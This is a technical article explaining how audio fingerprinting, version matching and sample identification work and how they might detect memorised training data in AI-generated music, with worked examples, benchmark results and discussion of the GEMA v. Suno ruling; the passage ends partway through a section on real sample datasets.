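# Music copy detection as a model for finding memorised output from generative AI

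## What is matched, and what it means for a model to memorise

Music copy detection is the automatic recognition of existing music inside other audio. Online platforms use it to find songs in uploaded videos. The usual method reduces audio to a fingerprint, a compact code that changes little when someone compresses or edits the audio, and looks for that code in a reference collection of known works. Copy detection may also be useful for generative models, which are programs that produce new text, code, images or music after training on very large bodies of existing work. Occasionally a model reproduces a passage of its training data, and searching its outputs against that data should catch such passages. How well this works depends on what the copy consists of, and a song in a generated track is a different sort of copy from a song in a video.

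When someone adds a hit song to a holiday video, the soundtrack contains the commercial recording itself. Compression may have dulled the sound, and somebody may be talking over the chorus, but the voice and drums are still the ones recorded in the studio. YouTube runs its own system, Content ID, to find such songs. Rights holders hire services such as Audible Magic and Pex for similar monitoring on dozens of other platforms, according to *How music AI content and copyright detection actually works*, a guide from the music-technology newsletter Water & Music.

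Staff and lawyers of GEMA, the German society that licenses music on behalf of composers, typed the lyrics and title of the German pop hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and the genre "Schlager" into Suno, a commercial music generator. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. The Munich Regional Court I (2026), which heard GEMA's lawsuit over this and five other songs, found that one of the resulting tracks had the tempo and key of the original and a nearly identical chorus melody. The court also found that the track had no intro, dropped a chord change in the verse, and started a rising figure before the last chorus a bar and a half early. GEMA, which won the case, describes such outputs as "indistinguishable" from the originals in its press statement *Court rules in favour of music creators*. The court's list of differences supports "recognisable" instead.

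### Recordings, compositions and degrees of copying

A recording captures one particular performance. A composition is the melody, harmony and lyrics of a song, whoever performs it. The two often have different owners, typically a record label for the recording and the songwriters and their publishers for the composition. The holiday video contains both, while the Suno track contains most of a composition in a performance that no musician gave. GEMA therefore asserted rights only in the musical works. It played the recordings in court only to illustrate the songs, and the judges compared the music by ear and from transcribed scores.

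Copies can keep much more or much less of the original than either of these, and the less they keep, the harder they are to find. Identical files are easy to find because a computer can calculate a short checksum from the bytes of each file and compare the two. Trimming a second off the start or saving the song in another format changes the checksum, although a listener would notice nothing. Audio fingerprints are designed to find these near-duplicates. The holiday video is also a near-duplicate, with some chatter over the song.

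An altered sample is harder to match. In music, a sample is a piece of an existing recording reused in a new one, and producers usually change it. They may speed it up, shift its pitch, or loop two seconds of it and add new drums on top. Some of the original sound remains, but it is short, altered and partly covered. A new performance contains none of the original sound, so a system that links a cover to the original song has to recognise the composition despite changes in instrument, tempo, timbre and recording conditions. Researchers call this task version identification or version matching.

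At the far end, tracks share a style but no particular passage, and it is doubtful whether there is anything to find. Listeners disagree about overall musical similarity, so Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026) divided it into separate attributes in *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*. They played 83 experts short excerpts in sets of three, 300 sets in all, and asked which of two candidates matched the reference in melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre, each judged separately. The experts reached measurable agreement on these narrower questions, but the computed similarity scores only partly matched their judgements.

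A system can also detect one attribute but not another. Audible Magic's cover detection can establish that a "Michael Jackson AI cover" is a version of a Jackson song, but Water & Music point out that it cannot determine whether the voice imitates Jackson or somebody else. Some musical material is also common to more than one work. The Munich Regional Court I noted that part of the verse of "Rasputin", another of the six songs, clearly resembles a Turkish folk song. A generated track that repeated those bars would match both works, and the melody alone would not show which one it came from.

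### The parts of a matching system

Every matching system has four parts: a reference collection, a way of computing fingerprints, a search, and a decision. The system computes a fingerprint for each stored work in advance. When a query arrives, it computes the query's fingerprint in the same way, finds the closest stored fingerprints, and decides whether the best of them is close enough to count as a match.

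The reference collection changes most when the query comes from a model. A video platform's collection consists of works that rights holders have supplied because they want them found. Finding memorised output requires the model's training data, which outsiders seldom have. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) tabulates what music generation systems disclose about their data, and 43 of its 105 entries give the source only as undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. An outsider can use a commercial catalogue instead, but it would cover the hits and miss obscure recordings. It would also contain songs that the model never trained on, which can produce matches unrelated to memorisation.

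The fingerprint may have to change too. A code that describes the sound of a recording works for the holiday video, but Suno's version of "Atemlos" needs one that describes the tune. The search can stay much the same, since it still has to find the nearest codes among millions. The decision also looks the same, but a match means something different. An upload usually matches a recording because somebody copied it, whereas a generated track may resemble a song because the model memorised it, because the prompt supplied part of the resemblance, or because both tracks follow the same genre convention.

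Determining whether a model generated a track is a separate task, and most vendors use different technology and reference data for it.

### How a music generator makes sound

Digital audio is a list of numbers, tens of thousands for each second. Most music generators work on a much shorter description, which an encoder makes from the audio. The generator produces new descriptions of the same kind, and a decoder turns those into sound. The description can be a series of tokens, each chosen from a fixed table, or a series of latent vectors, which are lists of real numbers.

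Modrzejewski and colleagues work through the arithmetic of how MusicGen, an open model from Meta, represents audio as tokens. Its audio has 32,000 values per second. The encoder cuts these into blocks of 640, or 50 blocks per second, and describes each block with four tokens from tables of 2,048 entries. The first token gives a rough version of the block, and each later one corrects some of the remaining error. A second of music therefore takes 200 tokens, or about 2,200 bits, and a 30-second clip takes 6,000 tokens. Storing the same audio at 16 bits per value would take 512,000 bits per second, more than 230 times as much, so the encoder necessarily discards a good deal of information.

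A token model like MusicGen uses the prompt and the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats. (Engineers call this random draw "sampling", which is unrelated to reusing part of a record.) A diffusion model starts from random noise in the space of latent vectors. At each step, it estimates the noise across the whole excerpt and removes a little of it, until a clean description remains. Suno's system contains a model of each type.

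In both cases, the computation uses the model's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly the nodes of a neural network influence one another. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over billions of calculations so that the outputs share the statistical properties of the training data. The finished model contains no audio files, so all its output is newly synthesised sound, even a passage that any listener would call a copy.

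This makes an identical file very unlikely, but some generated copies may still be easier to find than a cover version. If MusicGen emitted exactly the 6,000 tokens that its encoder assigns to a training clip, the decoder would produce the same audio as compressing and restoring that clip. The result would be a near-duplicate of the recording, which an ordinary fingerprint might well catch. If the tokens instead carried the same tune with a different singer and different instruments, the result would be a new performance. The "Atemlos" track is closer to this second case.

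### Memorisation and regurgitation

Memorisation is a state of the model. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), a computer scientist and a law professor, say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. A model regurgitates when such a copy appears in its output, whatever the user intended. Cooper and Grimmelmann call it extraction when the user set out to obtain the copy.

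On one account, memorisation happens during training, and regurgitation is a later symptom of it. On a competing view, the copying happens in the prompt, and the model is a neutral tool. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it showed that GPT-4, given the opening of a Times article, would continue with long passages of the real text, with only scattered changes. OpenAI replied that the Times had manipulated the model, and the economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could equally find the day's lead article on a toothpick, given sufficiently exact instructions on where to measure and how to translate the measurements into English.

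Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that training has encoded features of particular works in a model's weights, so the model is not neutral between outputs. The toothpick comparison also fails because instructions precise enough to read an article off a toothpick would have to contain the article. A short prompt that makes a model output pages of text does not contain those pages, so the text must come from the model. GEMA's prompts contained the words of "Atemlos" but none of its notes, so the same is true of the notes.

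"Nearly exact" is harder to define for music than for text, where one can line up the words and count the differences. The "Atemlos" output is close to exact as a chorus melody but far from exact as a recording. The Munich Regional Court I used a looser test than Cooper and Grimmelmann's. It required the weights to have taken in at least part of a training item's content, not just patterns and correlations, but the copy did not have to be complete or exact. Batlle-Roca and colleagues make a related distinction between exact reproductions, which may reflect memorisation of a specific item, and approximate ones, which can also emerge from general statistical patterns. An auditor who counts only copied recordings will therefore report less memorisation than one who also counts copied compositions in the same outputs.

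A matching system that checks outputs can detect only regurgitation. If it finds nothing, the model may still have memorised the song and may reproduce it with another prompt or random draw. An operator can also block copies before they reach the user, for instance by checking each output against a database of copyrighted works, but this leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

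Many of the systems that look for looser kinds of copying use an embedding as the fingerprint. An embedding is a list of hundreds of numbers that a neural network computes for an item. Items the network treats as alike get embeddings that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which multiplies two embeddings entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of their lengths as vectors.

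cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose a generated track has the embedding (3, 4), and two songs in the reference collection have (4, 3) and (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. The first song scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the second 15 / 25 = 0.60. A system that declares a match only above a threshold of 0.90 would report the first song and ignore the second.

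A similarity score of 0.96 can mean different things depending on how the network was trained. Some widely used embeddings come from networks trained to place a recording near its written description. Two unrelated piano ballads that fit the same description can therefore score high even if they have no bars in common.

Precision is the share of declared matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true copies that the system finds. Suppose the system checks 1,000 generated tracks, 20 of which contain a passage from the training data. If it declares 25 matches at a threshold of 0.90 and 15 are correct, precision is 15/25, or 60%, and recall is 15/20, or 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 might reduce the declared matches to 10, with 9 correct, which would raise precision to 90% and lower recall to 45%.

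Precision also depends on how common copies are. At the lower threshold, the system raised 10 false alarms on 980 clean tracks, about 1%. On another 1,000 tracks with only 2 true copies, it would again raise about 10 false alarms and find one or two of the copies. Precision would drop to roughly 13%, though the system is unchanged. Precision measured on a test set with many copies is therefore a poor guide to the detector's precision on a generator that rarely reproduces its training data.

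## How a fingerprint identifies a recording

A phone in a bar records the song along with nearby conversation and the echo of the room. To identify the song, a system needs a feature of the sound that changes little despite the noise and echo, but still distinguishes the song from millions of others. Wang's method for Shazam uses the loudest points in the sound, while Haitsma and Kalker's method for Philips uses the way energy shifts between neighbouring frequency bands. Newer systems train a neural network to find stable features. All of these methods work well when the query contains the stored recording, even when it is noisy, but much less well on a different performance of the same song.

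### Pairs of peaks

Shazam began as a song-recognition service for mobile phones. Wang's *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (2003) described how it searched more than 1.8 million tracks. The company has probably changed its algorithm since Apple bought it in 2018, according to TechSpot's guide to the method, but the core principles of audio identification have stayed the same.

The method starts from a spectrogram, a grid of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. It keeps only the positions of the peaks, the points with more energy than all their neighbours, and discards their loudness. This leaves a sparse scatter of dots. Turning up the bass makes some peaks louder but hardly moves them. Background talk hides some peaks and adds others, but the rest stay where they were.

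A single dot does little to identify a song. If the spectrogram has 1,024 frequency steps, most songs contain dots at nearly all of them. The system therefore pairs each dot, called the anchor, with several dots in a zone just after it. It turns each pair into one number, a hash, which combines the two dots' frequencies and the time gap between them. With 10 bits for each of these three values, there are about a billion possible hashes, so an accidental match is about a million times rarer than with single dots.

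Pairing has a cost, because a hash survives only if both its dots do. If noise wipes out half the dots, only a quarter of the pairs remain. Wang compensates by giving each anchor about ten partners. If each dot survives with probability p and each anchor has F partners, the probability that an anchor survives with at least one partner is

p × [1 − (1 − p)^F]

For p = 0.5 and F = 10, this is 0.4995, almost the same as for a single dot. The index takes about ten times as much space, and Wang estimates that the search runs about 10,000 times faster.

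The index lists every hash in the collection along with its track and the time of its anchor. When a query arrives, the system computes its hashes and looks each one up. Some will match the wrong songs by chance, so the system also checks the timing.

Suppose the query has hashes at 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0 seconds, and the index lists the same three hashes in one song at 61.0, 62.5 and 64.0 seconds. Subtracting the query time from the song time gives 60 seconds in every case, as expected if the query begins one minute into the song. Another song might contain the same three hashes at 12.3, 140.2 and 75.1 seconds. Its differences are 11.3, 137.7 and 71.1 seconds, which are all different. For each song, the system makes a histogram of these differences and uses the height of the tallest bar as the score. The first song scores 3 and the second scores 1.

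Real queries produce far more hashes, and Wang found that 1–2% of them surviving can be enough to identify a badly corrupted 15-second query. He also mixed noise from a pub into 250 excerpts and searched for them among 10,000 tracks. The system recognised half of the 15-second excerpts when the noise was about eight times as powerful as the music, and half of the 5-second excerpts when it was twice as powerful. If several songs are playing at once, each can produce its own bar, so the system can identify them all.

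A change of speed disrupts matching more than noise does. Playing a record 4% faster raises every frequency by 4% and shortens every time gap, which changes most of the hashes. Any hashes that still match no longer give the same offset, because the query gets steadily further ahead of the stored track.

### Counting wrong bits

A year before Wang's paper, Haitsma and Kalker's *A Highly Robust Audio Fingerprinting System* described a fingerprint of the whole recording, not just its peaks. Their method divides the range from 300 to 2,000 Hz into 33 frequency bands. It measures the energy in each band over a 0.37-second window, moves the window forward 11.6 milliseconds, and measures again.

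Each pair of neighbouring bands yields one bit. Writing E(n, m) for the energy of band m in window n, the bit is 1 if

[E(n, m) − E(n, m+1)] − [E(n−1, m) − E(n−1, m+1)] > 0

and 0 otherwise. If two neighbouring bands had energies of 8 and 6 in the last window and have 9 and 5 now, the gap has grown from 2 to 4, so the bit is 1. Turning up the volume scales all four numbers and leaves the bit unchanged. The 33 bands give 32 bits per window, and 256 consecutive windows form a block of 8,192 bits, which covers about three seconds.

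To compare two blocks, the system calculates the share of bits that differ, called the bit error rate. Blocks from two unrelated pieces of music differ in about half their bits. Haitsma and Kalker declare a match when the rate is below 0.35, meaning that fewer than about 2,867 of the 8,192 bits differ.

The threshold comes from a statistical model. If every bit were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the error rate between unrelated blocks would have a standard deviation of 0.0055. But the windows overlap heavily, so successive bits tend to agree, which raises the standard deviation. It was 0.0148 across 100,000 random pairs of real blocks. The model therefore uses three times the theoretical figure, which puts the threshold about nine standard deviations below the average for unrelated music. It predicts a false-match probability of 3.6 × 10⁻²⁰ per comparison. A sample of 100,000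 pairs is too small to test that prediction, so it depends on the model holding far beyond the data.

Haitsma and Kalker tested robustness on excerpts from four songs. MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second changed about 8% of the bits. A mobile phone connection with poor reception changed 25–32%, still under the threshold for a match. Playing the songs 4% faster or slower changed 36–47%, so the match failed. Changing the tempo by 4% but keeping the pitch changed only 17–21%. Most of the changed bits therefore come from the shift in frequency, which moves energy from one band into the next.

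Finding the closest block is harder than looking up an exact hash. A collection of 10,000 five-minute songs has about 250 million possible positions, and comparing a query with all of them took about 20 minutes on a PC of the time. Haitsma and Kalker assumed that at least one of the query's 256 short codes would have no errors. Their system looks up each code and compares full blocks only at the positions it finds, about 300 on average, which takes 1.5 milliseconds. For noisier queries, it also tries flipping the least reliable bits, those where the energy difference was close to zero.

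### Learning from distorted copies

A neural fingerprint replaces these hand-picked features with an embedding. In *Neural Audio Fingerprint for High-specific Audio Retrieval based on Contrastive Learning*, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a network to turn one second of audio into an embedding of 128 numbers. The system, which later papers call NAFP, computes a new embedding every half second, so successive segments overlap.

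The training needs no labels. Chang and colleagues took short clips of music and made a distorted copy of each. They shifted the copy by up to 0.2 seconds, mixed in noise from pubs and underground trains, and simulated the echo of a room and the sound of a cheap microphone. They used contrastive learning, which trains the network to give a clip and its copy similar embeddings and to keep both away from the embeddings of all the other clips.

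Each training step uses a batch of 640 clips, half of them originals and half their copies. For clip i and its partner j, the training minimises

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(a(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(a(i, k)/τ) ]

where a is the cosine similarity, the sum runs over every clip k in the batch except i itself, and τ is a constant, here 0.05. The fraction inside the logarithm can be read as the probability of picking the right partner out of the other 639 clips. Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.8 and all the others have 0.3. The probability is then about 97%. If just one unrelated clip rises to 0.75, it drops to about 72%. The near misses therefore contribute most to the loss, and training mainly pushes those apart. Larger batches contain more of them, which probably explains why raising the batch size from 120 to 640 raised accuracy on one-second queries from 56% to 62%.

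When Chang and colleagues trained the same network without the distorted copies, it identified none of the test queries, even those ten seconds long.

The system looks for the stored embeddings closest to each segment of the query. The test collection of 100,000 songs contained about 56 million embeddings, too many to compare one by one quickly, so the system divides them into groups and searches only the most promising ones. A ten-second query has 19 overlapping segments. As in Wang's method, the system subtracts each segment's position in the query from the position of its match, which gives a possible starting point in the song. It then adds up the similarities between the query's segments and the stored segments from that point on. The system found the exact position in the right song for 62.2% of one-second queries and 95.6% of ten-second ones.

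On a smaller collection of 10,000 half-minute clips, NAFP identified 99.5% of six-second queries, compared with 69.6% for Dejavu, an open-source program built on the older methods. A smaller version of NAFP needed less than a tenth of Dejavu's storage.

### Which distortions break a match

A network learns to ignore the kinds of changes included in its training, and NAFP's training left out changes of pitch and tempo. Singh, Bhat and colleagues at the company SoundPatrol and Cornell University added both, along with filtering and compression, in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models* (2025). They also started from foundation models, large networks that had already learned general features from a great deal of audio. MuQ and MERT were trained on music, and BEATs on sound in general. They compared their fingerprints with others, including NAFP, Dejavu and GraFPrint,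 which uses a graph neural network.

The test used distorted ten-second excerpts from 1,000 tracks as queries to search a set of 5,000 tracks. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the right track came first. For the foundation models, it shows results for the versions whose weights Singh and colleagues adjusted during fingerprint training.

| Distortion | MuQ | MERT | BEATs | GraFPrint | NAFP | Dejavu |
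|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time stretch | 96 | 100 | 84 | 58 | 39 | 25 |
| Pitch shift | 94 | 92 | 89 | 97 | 91 | 91 |
| Time stretch and pitch shift | 87 | 81 | 73 | 67 | 55 | 12 |
| Noise | 97 | 87 | 84 | 90 | 84 | 71 |
| Reverberation | 100 | 98 | 91 | 84 | 86 | 80 |
| Reverberation and noise | 90 | 78 | 77 | 80 | 78 | 52 |
| Middle frequencies only | 63 | 32 | 27 | 15 | 18 | 9 |
| High frequencies only | 73 | 35 | 39 | 47 | 42 | 12 |
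| Low frequencies only | 74 | 70 | 76 | 95 | 96 | 87 |
| Echo | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| Encodec compression | 96 | 44 | 33 | 17 | 10 | 3 |

MuQ has the highest average, 88%, compared with 68% for GraFPrint and 63% for NAFP. It is weaker on filtered audio, and NAFP does much better than MuQ when only the low frequencies remain.

The Encodec row matters most for generated music because Encodec is a neural codec that turns audio into tokens and back, as MusicGen's encoder and decoder do. After Encodec processing, NAFP recognised one excerpt in ten and Dejavu hardly any. A generator could therefore reproduce a training clip token for token and still go undetected by an ordinary fingerprint. MuQ recognised 96% of the excerpts, so enough of the recording survives for a suitably trained network to identify it.

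Dejavu's 91% under pitch shifting is odd. It builds its hashes from the frequencies of peaks, so a shift of several semitones should change nearly all of them. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) reports a later benchmark of audfprint, another peak-based program. With the pitch raised by two semitones, audfprint ranked the right recording first for only 7% of queries. That fits the design much better, and it would be unwise to rely on peak hashes when the pitch may have changed.

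Kazempourradi and colleagues also required each system to reject queries that had no match in the collection. They set the thresholds so that about 1% of these queries would produce a false match, then applied 20 kinds of distortion. NMFP, a newer neural fingerprint, found 86% of the true matches, although some of the test tracks may have been in its training data. Chromaprint, an open-source fingerprint that works on frequency bands, found 70%, and audfprint found 66%. When other music played as loudly as the query, audfprint found 88% but Chromaprint found only 27%, because the sparse peaks audfprint uses survive mixing better than Chromaprint's whole bands.

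Simulated distortions can also overstate a neural system's accuracy. Li (2026), in *POLARIS*, played 1,488 excerpts through a laptop's speakers and recorded them on a phone about 1.6 metres away. POLARIS, which involves no training, selects peaks that stand out from their local background and groups them in threes. It identified 84.6% of these recordings, while the neural system NMFP identified 74.3%. On simulated distortions, NMFP did better, with 99.0% against 94.1%. Neither test included changes of pitch or tempo.

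In *Unified Music Identification for Tracks and Versions*, Araz, Serrà and colleagues (2026) tested such changes on a collection of about 116,000 tracks. NMFP identified 97.4% of clean ten-second excerpts but only 48.8% after edits that could shift the pitch by up to an octave or change the speed by up to a factor of two. A quarter of the edited excerpts had no change of pitch, tempo or speed, so the rate for the rest must be lower.

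### How false matches grow with the collection

Every extra recording in a collection is another chance to match the wrong one. If a single comparison produces a false match with probability p, and a query goes through N independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each comparison gives a false match once in ten billion times (p = 10⁻¹⁰), a query against a hundred million stored fingerprints (N = 10⁸) has about a 1% chance of at least one false match. The chance rises to 9.5% with a billion fingerprints and 63% with ten billion.

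Similar recordings tend to produce errors together, so the comparisons are not independent. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore use a bound that does not require independence. If each comparison has probability p of a false match, the probability of at least one false match among N references is at most N × p. With ten million references, p must be 10⁻⁹ or less for this bound to guarantee false matches in no more than 1% of queries. Their tests were too small to measure error rates that low.

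N is the number of fingerprints. At two embeddings per second, a four-minute song has 480 fingerprints, so 10⁸ fingerprints cover only about 200,000 songs. A catalogue of 100 million songs would have about 48 billion fingerprints, and at p = 10⁻¹⁰ nearly every query would falsely match at least one of them.

A longer query is also more likely to produce a false match. A three-minute generated track contains 60 separate three-second excerpts. If each has a 1% chance of a false match, and the chances are independent, the track has a 45% chance of at least one.

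Systems avoid this by declaring a match only when several fingerprints in a row point to the same song at a consistent offset, which seldom happens by accident. Wang bases the required score on the scores of wrong songs. He estimates how high the best of them is likely to be, given the number of tracks in the collection, and sets a threshold that limits false matches to an acceptable share of queries, such as 0.1% or 0.01%. The threshold has to rise as the collection grows, so some faint but genuine matches fall below it.

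A larger collection can also cause a system to rank a wrong recording above the right one. Measuring this effect requires far more music than most researchers can obtain. In *Scalable Evaluation for Audio Identification via Synthetic Latent Fingerprint Generation*, Bhattacharjee, Pasini and Benetos (2025) generated fingerprints directly, without any audio. For each fingerprinting system, they trained a model to turn random noise into embeddings that resemble those of real songs. They then added these synthetic embeddings to a real collection as distractors, wrong answers that compete with the right one. Accuracy fell at nearly the same rate with synthetic distractors as with real ones, at the collection sizes where they had both.

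Synthetic distractors simulated larger collections. With one million distractors, NAFP ranked the right song first for 59% of one-second queries, and with 100 million for 38%. GraFPrint fell from 58% to 40%, and NMFP from 69% to 59%. PeakNetFP, a small network designed to withstand extreme time stretching, fell from 52% to 23%. Each system was tested on the distortions it was trained on, so the size of the drop is more informative than the ranking. NAFP's earlier results suggest that longer queries would do better.

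Real catalogues contain the same recording more than once, a problem that synthetic distractors probably understate. In the audio tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues, some tracks appeared under two identifiers. The systems matched these perfectly, but the benchmark at first counted the matches as errors. Excluding them required a threshold so high that Chromaprint's detection rate was only 36%. The rate was 70% once the researchers had dealt with the duplicates. A training set with several copies of a hit song would cause the same problem unless its owner grouped the copies first.

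### Why a new rendering can escape

When a generator outputs a stored song's tune in a new performance, a listener may recognise it at once while the search finds nothing.

Peak hashes are unlikely to match a new rendering of a song because they depend on fine detail. A new voice has overtones of different strengths, so different points become peaks. Notes begin slightly earlier or later, which changes the time gaps between peaks. Wang did not expect the method to work on live recordings, and when Shazam recognised a few artists in concert, he suspected that they were lip-synching. The method could pick the right performance out of several by the same artist, even when they sounded almost identical. This precision is useful for identifying which recording someone uploaded.

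Haitsma and Kalker's bits have much the same limitation. Each bit records how energy moves between two narrow frequency bands, which depends on the instruments and the mix as well as the notes.

A neural fingerprint could in principle be trained to ignore the singer, but the training described here does not do this. Every matching pair consists of a recording and a distorted copy of it. Noise, echo and even a change of pitch leave the performance the same. If another performance of the song happens to be in the batch, the training treats it as a non-match and makes its fingerprint less similar to the recording's.

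Araz and colleagues measured the size of this effect by using NMFP, which was very accurate on clean excerpts, to search the same collection for other versions of the same songs. It scored 0.010 in mean average precision, which is 1 when all the correct versions come first and close to 0 when they are scattered far down the list.

*Turning music identification into a neural forward pass* (2026) tested GraFPrint on 1,000 songs. GraFPrint identified 96.0% of the original recordings, 89.8% of the radio edits and 29.8% of the live versions. A radio edit usually reuses most of the studio recording, whereas a live version is a new performance. The collection was also much smaller than the one Araz and colleagues used, so fewer wrong songs could outrank the right one.

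Suno's version of "Atemlos" resembles a live version more than a radio edit, so a recording fingerprint could miss it even if the collection contains the original. A search that finds no match therefore doesn't rule out that the composition was copied.

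## How altered samples and new performances of a song are found

Ordinary fingerprints often miss altered samples and usually miss new performances. Researchers have built sample identification systems to find samples and version matching systems to find covers. Both tolerate far more change than fingerprints do, but the more change a system tolerates, the more likely it is to match unrelated songs.

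### Why samples escape fingerprints

In *Sample Identification in Hip Hop Music* (2013), Van Balen, Serrà and Haro point out that producers often filter a sample, change its speed and add other instruments. Some samples last a second or less. Filtering removes peaks that Wang's method relies on, the added instruments create new ones, and even a small change of speed alters most of the hashes. Drum samples are also a problem because peak hashes are good at picking out notes from background noise, and a drum hit is much like noise.

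Van Balen and colleagues also built the test collection that later researchers call Sample100. It has 76 hip-hop tracks as queries (some later papers use 75), the 68 songs they sample, and 320 other songs that none of the queries sample. For each query, a system ranks all 388 candidates. The collection leaves out film dialogue and also interpolations, in which a producer re-records part of a song instead of copying it.

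The usual score is mean average precision. For each correct song in a query's ranked list, one calculates the share of songs up to and including it that are correct. The average of these shares is the query's average precision. Suppose a track samples two songs, and the system ranks them first and fourth. The shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. If another track samples one song and the system ranks it fifth, its average precision is 1/5, or 0.2. The mean average precision over the two queries is 0.475.

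On Sample100, a random ranking scores about 0.017. Most queries have only one or two correct songs, so the score is usually close to the share of queries for which a correct song comes first.

### Adapting peak hashes

Van Balen and colleagues started from an open-source version of Wang's method. They cut each query into overlapping chunks, looked up each chunk's hashes, and ranked the candidates by the number of matching hashes. With the default settings, this scored 0.114. Using more peaks and more pairs hardly helped by itself. The score doubled to about 0.23 when they also lengthened the analysis window and lowered the audio's sample rate to 2,000 values per second, which removes most of the spectrum and leaves only frequencies below 1,000 Hz.

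Producers traditionally changed a sample's pitch by playing it faster or slower, which changes pitch and tempo by the same factor. Van Balen and colleagues therefore searched with nine copies of each query, resampled at half-semitone steps, and rescaled the hashes of each copy to cover the pitches in between. They took the peaks from a constant-Q spectrogram, in which each frequency step is the same musical interval. A change of pitch moves every peak by the same number of steps, so the number of steps between two peaks stays the same.

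The score rose to 0.390 when the search covered speed changes of up to 2.5 semitones in either direction. The right song came first for 29 of the 76 queries, up from about 15. The search does not account for separate changes to pitch and tempo, which modern software can make.

Panako, another open-source fingerprint, is designed to tolerate changes of pitch and tempo. It groups peaks in threes and stores only the differences between their frequencies and the ratios between their time gaps, neither of which should change when a producer transposes or stretches a sample. Cheston, Van Balen and Durand (2025) tested it on Sample100 in *Automatic Identification of Samples in Hip-Hop Music*. They lowered its matching requirements because a five-second sample makes up only about 2% of a typical song, but it still scored 0.009, no better than a random ranking. They suspect it can't handle changes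 of pitch and tempo when other instruments also cover the sample.

### Learning from artificial samples

Given enough examples, a neural network could learn to recognise a sample despite all these changes at once. No large public set of real samples existed at the time, so Cheston and colleagues made artificial ones. They took 30-second excerpts from about 29,000 freely available recordings and split each into vocals, drums and harmony, using a source separation program, which estimates the individual parts, or stems, of a finished mix. They then used one or two of the stems as the "sample".

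Each training pair consists of the sample stems alone and an altered copy of them inside a mix. To make the copy, Cheston and colleagues applied random effects such as filtering and distortion to the sample and added the excerpt's other stems. They then changed the pitch or tempo of the whole mix, or chopped it up by repeating, removing or reversing short pieces. The network takes the constant-Q spectrogram of a five-second clip and produces an embedding of 2,048 numbers. As with NAFP, training makes the two embeddings in a pair similar.

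The system compares two full songs by computing embeddings for overlapping five-second windows of each and taking the highest cosine similarity between any two windows as the score. A two-second loop can therefore produce a match even if the rest of the song is different. The system scored 0.441 on Sample100 and ranked a correct song first for 33 queries, four more than the adapted peak hashes did. It also matched Foreigner's "Cold as Ice" to the M.O.P. track of the same name, which plays the sample five semitones higher, a larger shift than any in the system's training.

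After listening again, Cheston and colleagues suspected that some of the samples the network missed were re-recorded by the producers, as Freddie Scott's "(You) Got What I Need" seems to have been for Biz Markie's "Just a Friend". Like a neural fingerprint, the network was trained only on pairs with the same underlying sound.

In *Refining Music Sample Identification with a Self-Supervised Graph Neural Network*, Bhattacharjee, Meresman Higgs and colleagues (2025) made their training pairs in much the same way but used a smaller network. The network divides the spectrogram of a four-second clip into patches and links each patch to the ones most similar to it, wherever they are in the clip. It repeatedly updates each patch with information from its linked patches, then averages all the patches into a fingerprint of 128 numbers.

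A quick search of the fingerprints produces a list of candidate segments. A second network compares the patches of the query and each candidate in more detail, discards the unlikely candidates and ranks the rest. The whole system has 9% as many weights as Cheston and colleagues' network and scored about the same, at 0.442. Without the second network it scored 0.416.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had musicians annotate Sample100 in more detail, which let them see which samples are hardest to identify. Their system scored 0.503 on samples whose tempo had changed by less than 5% and 0.340 on the rest. It did better on riffs (0.471) than on drum beats (0.391), perhaps because producers often add percussion over a sampled beat. These figures need some caution, since Araz, Serrà and colleagues (2026) left the system out of their comparison in *Training Music Sample Identification Models on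 Real Sample Pairs*, partly because of unresolved questions about its reported results.

### Mixing the parts of different songs

Training pairs made from a single song are unrealistic, because the instruments around the sample are the ones that originally accompanied it. Source separation also leaves traces, such as a faint drum hit in the vocal stem, and a network might learn to match those traces instead of the music.

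Riou, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2025), in *Automatic Music Sample Identification with Multi-Track Contrastive Learning*, avoided both problems. They had separate instrument tracks for 21,000 recordings, so they didn't need source separation. They combined some instruments from one song with some from another, for example the bass and drums of song A with the vocals of song B. Training treated the full mixes of both A and B as correct matches for the result. They also varied pitch by up to six semitones and changed tempo by a factor of 0.7 to 1.5.

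Their system, SampleID, compares five-second windows in the same way as Cheston and colleagues' system. It scored 0.603 on Sample100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 either way. The interval is wide because the test has only 75 queries, but it excludes 0.441, so the improvement is probably real. Smaller differences on this benchmark would be weak evidence of a real improvement.

Clean instrument tracks seem to account for much of the gain. When Riou and colleagues mixed their recordings down and used source separation instead, the score fell to 0.466. Using pairs from single songs lowered the score only to 0.551, a drop within the margin of error. The network needs to be trained on changes of both pitch and tempo, since the score fell to 0.422 without the pitch changes and to 0.463 without the tempo changes.

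### Learning from real samples

Users of the website WhoSampled have reported many thousands of samples, usually with the approximate time each one appears in both songs. In *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification*, Araz, Lizarraga and colleagues (2026) turned part of this database into 79,111 training pairs and 8,463 test pairs. Most entries don't specify which part of the original the producer took, none give the length of the sample, and some samples are missing from the database.

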